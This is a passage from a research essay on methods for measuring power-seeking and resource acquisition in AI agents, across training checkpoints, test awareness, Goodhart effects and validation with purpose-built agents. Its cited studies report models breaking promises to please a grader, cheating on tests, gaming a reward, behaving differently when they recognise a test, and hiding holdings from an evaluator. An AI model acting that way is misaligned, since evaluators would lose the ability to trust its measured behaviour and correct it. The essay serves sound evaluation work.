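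The rise from 25.0% to 46.1% is a net change of 16 scenarios, and ten of those came from preference optimisation, before reinforcement learning began. Step 200 is the highest of 16 noisy readings and well above its neighbours, so part of the peak is probably chance. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at that step, compared with 88% for the final model. The evidence that reinforcement learning itself raised the rate is therefore weak.

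The later fall is better supported. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 scenarios changed from instrumental to non-instrumental and three changed the other way, a split that would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But the size of the fall depends on the threshold. The share of answers scoring at least 0.5 halved, while the average score fell only from 0.30 to 0.22. In a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% to 22.4%, but Alparslan and colleagues scored only those two checkpoints.

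Some of the fall might come from the test itself. The test capped each answer at a length of 1,024, presumably in tokens. If reinforcement learning taught the model to reason at greater length, more answers could have reached the cap before setting out any plan. The paper also tests whether harmful wording in the prompts explains the pattern. Removing a statistical trace of that wording left every checkpoint's average unchanged to three decimals. Such exact agreement suggests the method could not have changed the averages, so I would give this check little weight.

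Scoring only the final model would give an accurate figure for the system that people will use. But it would not show that an earlier stage of training had raised the rate, or that stopping at step 200 would have produced a model with nearly four times as many instrumental answers. Comparing the final model only with the fine-tuned one would wrongly suggest a steady decline. These results also do not directly measure acquisitiveness, since the model only wrote answers and none of the six behaviours is gathering resources.

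Other training runs have moved in the opposite direction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking, or how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards, in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise not to use a file-editing tool while working on a coding task.

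An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. Højmark and colleagues compare such rates using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 1 can't get much closer to that limit. On that scale, the gap between the two rates grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

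*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and saved a checkpoint every five steps. This kind of training can cause misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before the wider misbehaviour appeared. Evaluators should therefore use the same scenarios to score checkpoints from the start and end of each training stage, and several in between.

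### Errors that make an agent look restrained

An agent may hold little because it is incompetent. Suppose a hoarder tries to collect five tokens but each attempt succeeds only 60% of the time. It reaches the gate with three on average, the prudent number. The evaluator can detect this by telling the agent to collect as many tokens as possible. If it still averages three, it was already taking all it could. Grok 4 Fast gave up early on difficult tasks in SysAdmin and never reached the point at which other models began to cheat. None of its 1,576 commands touched the directory containing the tests (Azarm et al.). Incompetence can also raise a score, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Pro invented tasks.

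Episodes that end too early also lower the score. If the episode stops at the gate, the shopper has no use for extra tokens and takes three. A server that costs $100 and saves $4 a day pays for itself after 25 days, so a ten-day test would not show an agent buying one to save money. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that their runs may be too short for power-seeking to emerge and suggest tests lasting days or weeks. An evaluator should work out how long each resource takes to become worth acquiring and run the test for longer than that.

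#### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that realises it is in a test may gather less, so test awareness probably lowers the score in most cases. However, a model that treats the scenario as fiction could play along and gather more. Anthropic's Bloom tool writes and runs test scenarios for a chosen behaviour. Removing runs that seemed unrealistic, or in which the model showed awareness of the test, increased how often Bloom elicited the behaviour.

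Filtering works only if the evaluator can identify those runs. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activations of six open models could be used to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at most 6.1% of each model's answers to test prompts hinted at being in a test, and the activations barely predicted which answers did. For one of the models, OLMo-3-7B, the share of answers with such a hint was 3.7% after supervised fine-tuning, 2.5% after preference optimisation and 3.2% in the final model. Growing awareness of tests therefore probably does not explain the fall that Alparslan and colleagues found.

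*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures evaluation awareness by how often a model mentions a test unprompted and how well it can tell test transcripts from real ones when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained a model to emit a special marker when it recognised a test, instead of mentioning the test in words. The marker responded to test-like questions but not to cues about the purpose of a request, so even a built-in signal covers only some of the cues that could reveal a test.

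The notice at the gate could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because a capable model might treat them as a trap. An evaluator could likewise drop the notice and fine-tune a copy of the agent on documents that mention the fee. Fine-tuning changes the agent somewhat, so the evaluator should compare this copy with another fine-tuned on unrelated documents.

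#### Training against the measure

A measure becomes less informative if designers train an agent to score well on it. An agent that loses reward for each spare token may learn to want fewer tokens or to store value in something the evaluator does not count, and the measured excess falls in both cases.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) gives a small example of a score that stopped distinguishing good answers from long ones. Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B on legal questions but rewarded only the number of citations, the amount of legal jargon and the length. A separate score for how lawyerly the answers looked, built from the same features, rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the model stopped giving answers in the required form. A limit of 256 tokens probably cut many of them off.

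*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes when this is likely to happen. We can treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. Choosing the highest scorers still helps if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors, but otherwise the highest scores can mostly reflect error, and further optimisation can do harm. Hiding holdings is presumably easier for many agents than losing a learned tendency to acquire them, so heavy training on the count would favour hiding. The evaluator should keep at least one measure, such as the price test, out of training and run it in an environment the agent has not seen.

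### Trying the procedure on known agents

An evaluator can look for these errors by building agents with known tendencies and running the whole procedure on them. To build a prudent agent, the evaluator can train it at the gate with the true odds and the usual cost, then have it practice with posted fees. To build an acquisitive agent, the evaluator adds a reward bonus for each token it takes. With a bonus of 0.08, the agent should take five tokens at the usual price of 0.05 and drop to three once the price rises above 0.08. With a bonus of 0.15, it should keep taking five until the price passes 0.15. The price test works if it recovers the bonus the evaluator chose.

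An agent with a bonus of 0.04 takes three tokens at the usual price, as a prudent agent does. At a price of 0.02 it takes five, while the prudent agent still takes three. Testing agents with small bonuses shows how weak an appetite the procedure can detect. SysAdmin's control could not show this because it was openly power-seeking. The agents tested should also include a misinformed agent and a shopper, because a measure that flags every agent with five tokens would pass a test with only prudent agents and hoarders.

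*How to train your model organism* (2026) requires that an agent built to show a behaviour does so reliably and remains about as capable as the original model. Many of the earlier studies it compares checked the behaviour without fully checking general ability. If an agent built to hoard had also forgotten how to pay the fee, a low return might identify it because of that lost ability rather than its hoarding.

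In a published validation, Anthropic tested Bloom on ten versions of Claude, each instructed to show a particular quirk. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary model. A manual review of the tenth found that the ordinary model showed that quirk about as often.

Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively. They first instructed the model to serve one party and kept the runs in which it did so. They then rewrote its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction and trained on the result. Their measure recovered the intended loyalty in most tests, but the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to that version's training rather than to the measure. Its results had moved towards the user compared with the original model,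 which supports their explanation, but a validation is weak evidence for a measure if every failure is attributed to the agent. An evaluator should therefore confirm by other means that a trained agent has the intended tendency before running the measure on it.

A prudent agent should also take more when its task and permissions allow it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compared three versions of a model in 48 attempts each under restricted permissions. The base model completed the task safely 72.9% of the time, a version trained only on the task 25.0%, and a version trained with a penalty for violations 91.7%. An agent that had only learned to avoid resources would have passed this test but failed when permissions expanded. The version trained with the penalty instead used the additional resources lawfully and did more authorised work than the base model.

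### What to publish with a verdict

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the verdict or dispute it. An evaluator should publish:

- the resources counted, their weights, and what the agent held at the start;
- each reference policy, how the evaluator calculated it, and what information it used;
- the distribution of holdings and the task return in every condition, with the number of runs and the intervals;
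- the results of the capability tests, and the length of the episodes compared with the time that holdings take to pay off;
- the scenarios and the settings that produced them, as Anthropic asks of anyone who cites a Bloom score;
- the judge's instructions and its agreement with people, which for 11 candidate judges in Bloom ranged from a correlation of 0.23 to 0.86;
- the share of runs with signs of test recognition, and the verdict with and without those runs;
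- the checkpoints tested, and whether training used the measure or anything close to it;
- the results for the known agents, including any that the procedure misclassified.

If the score is a rate, the evaluator should also publish the starting rate and the cut-off. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) divides the increase in a behaviour's rate by the largest increase possible, 1 − r, where r is the base model's rate. A rise from 10% to 20% is 11% of the possible increase, while a rise from 80% to 90% is half. The paper lists every base rate so that readers can check the division, and it tests whether other cut-offs would change the ranking of the models.
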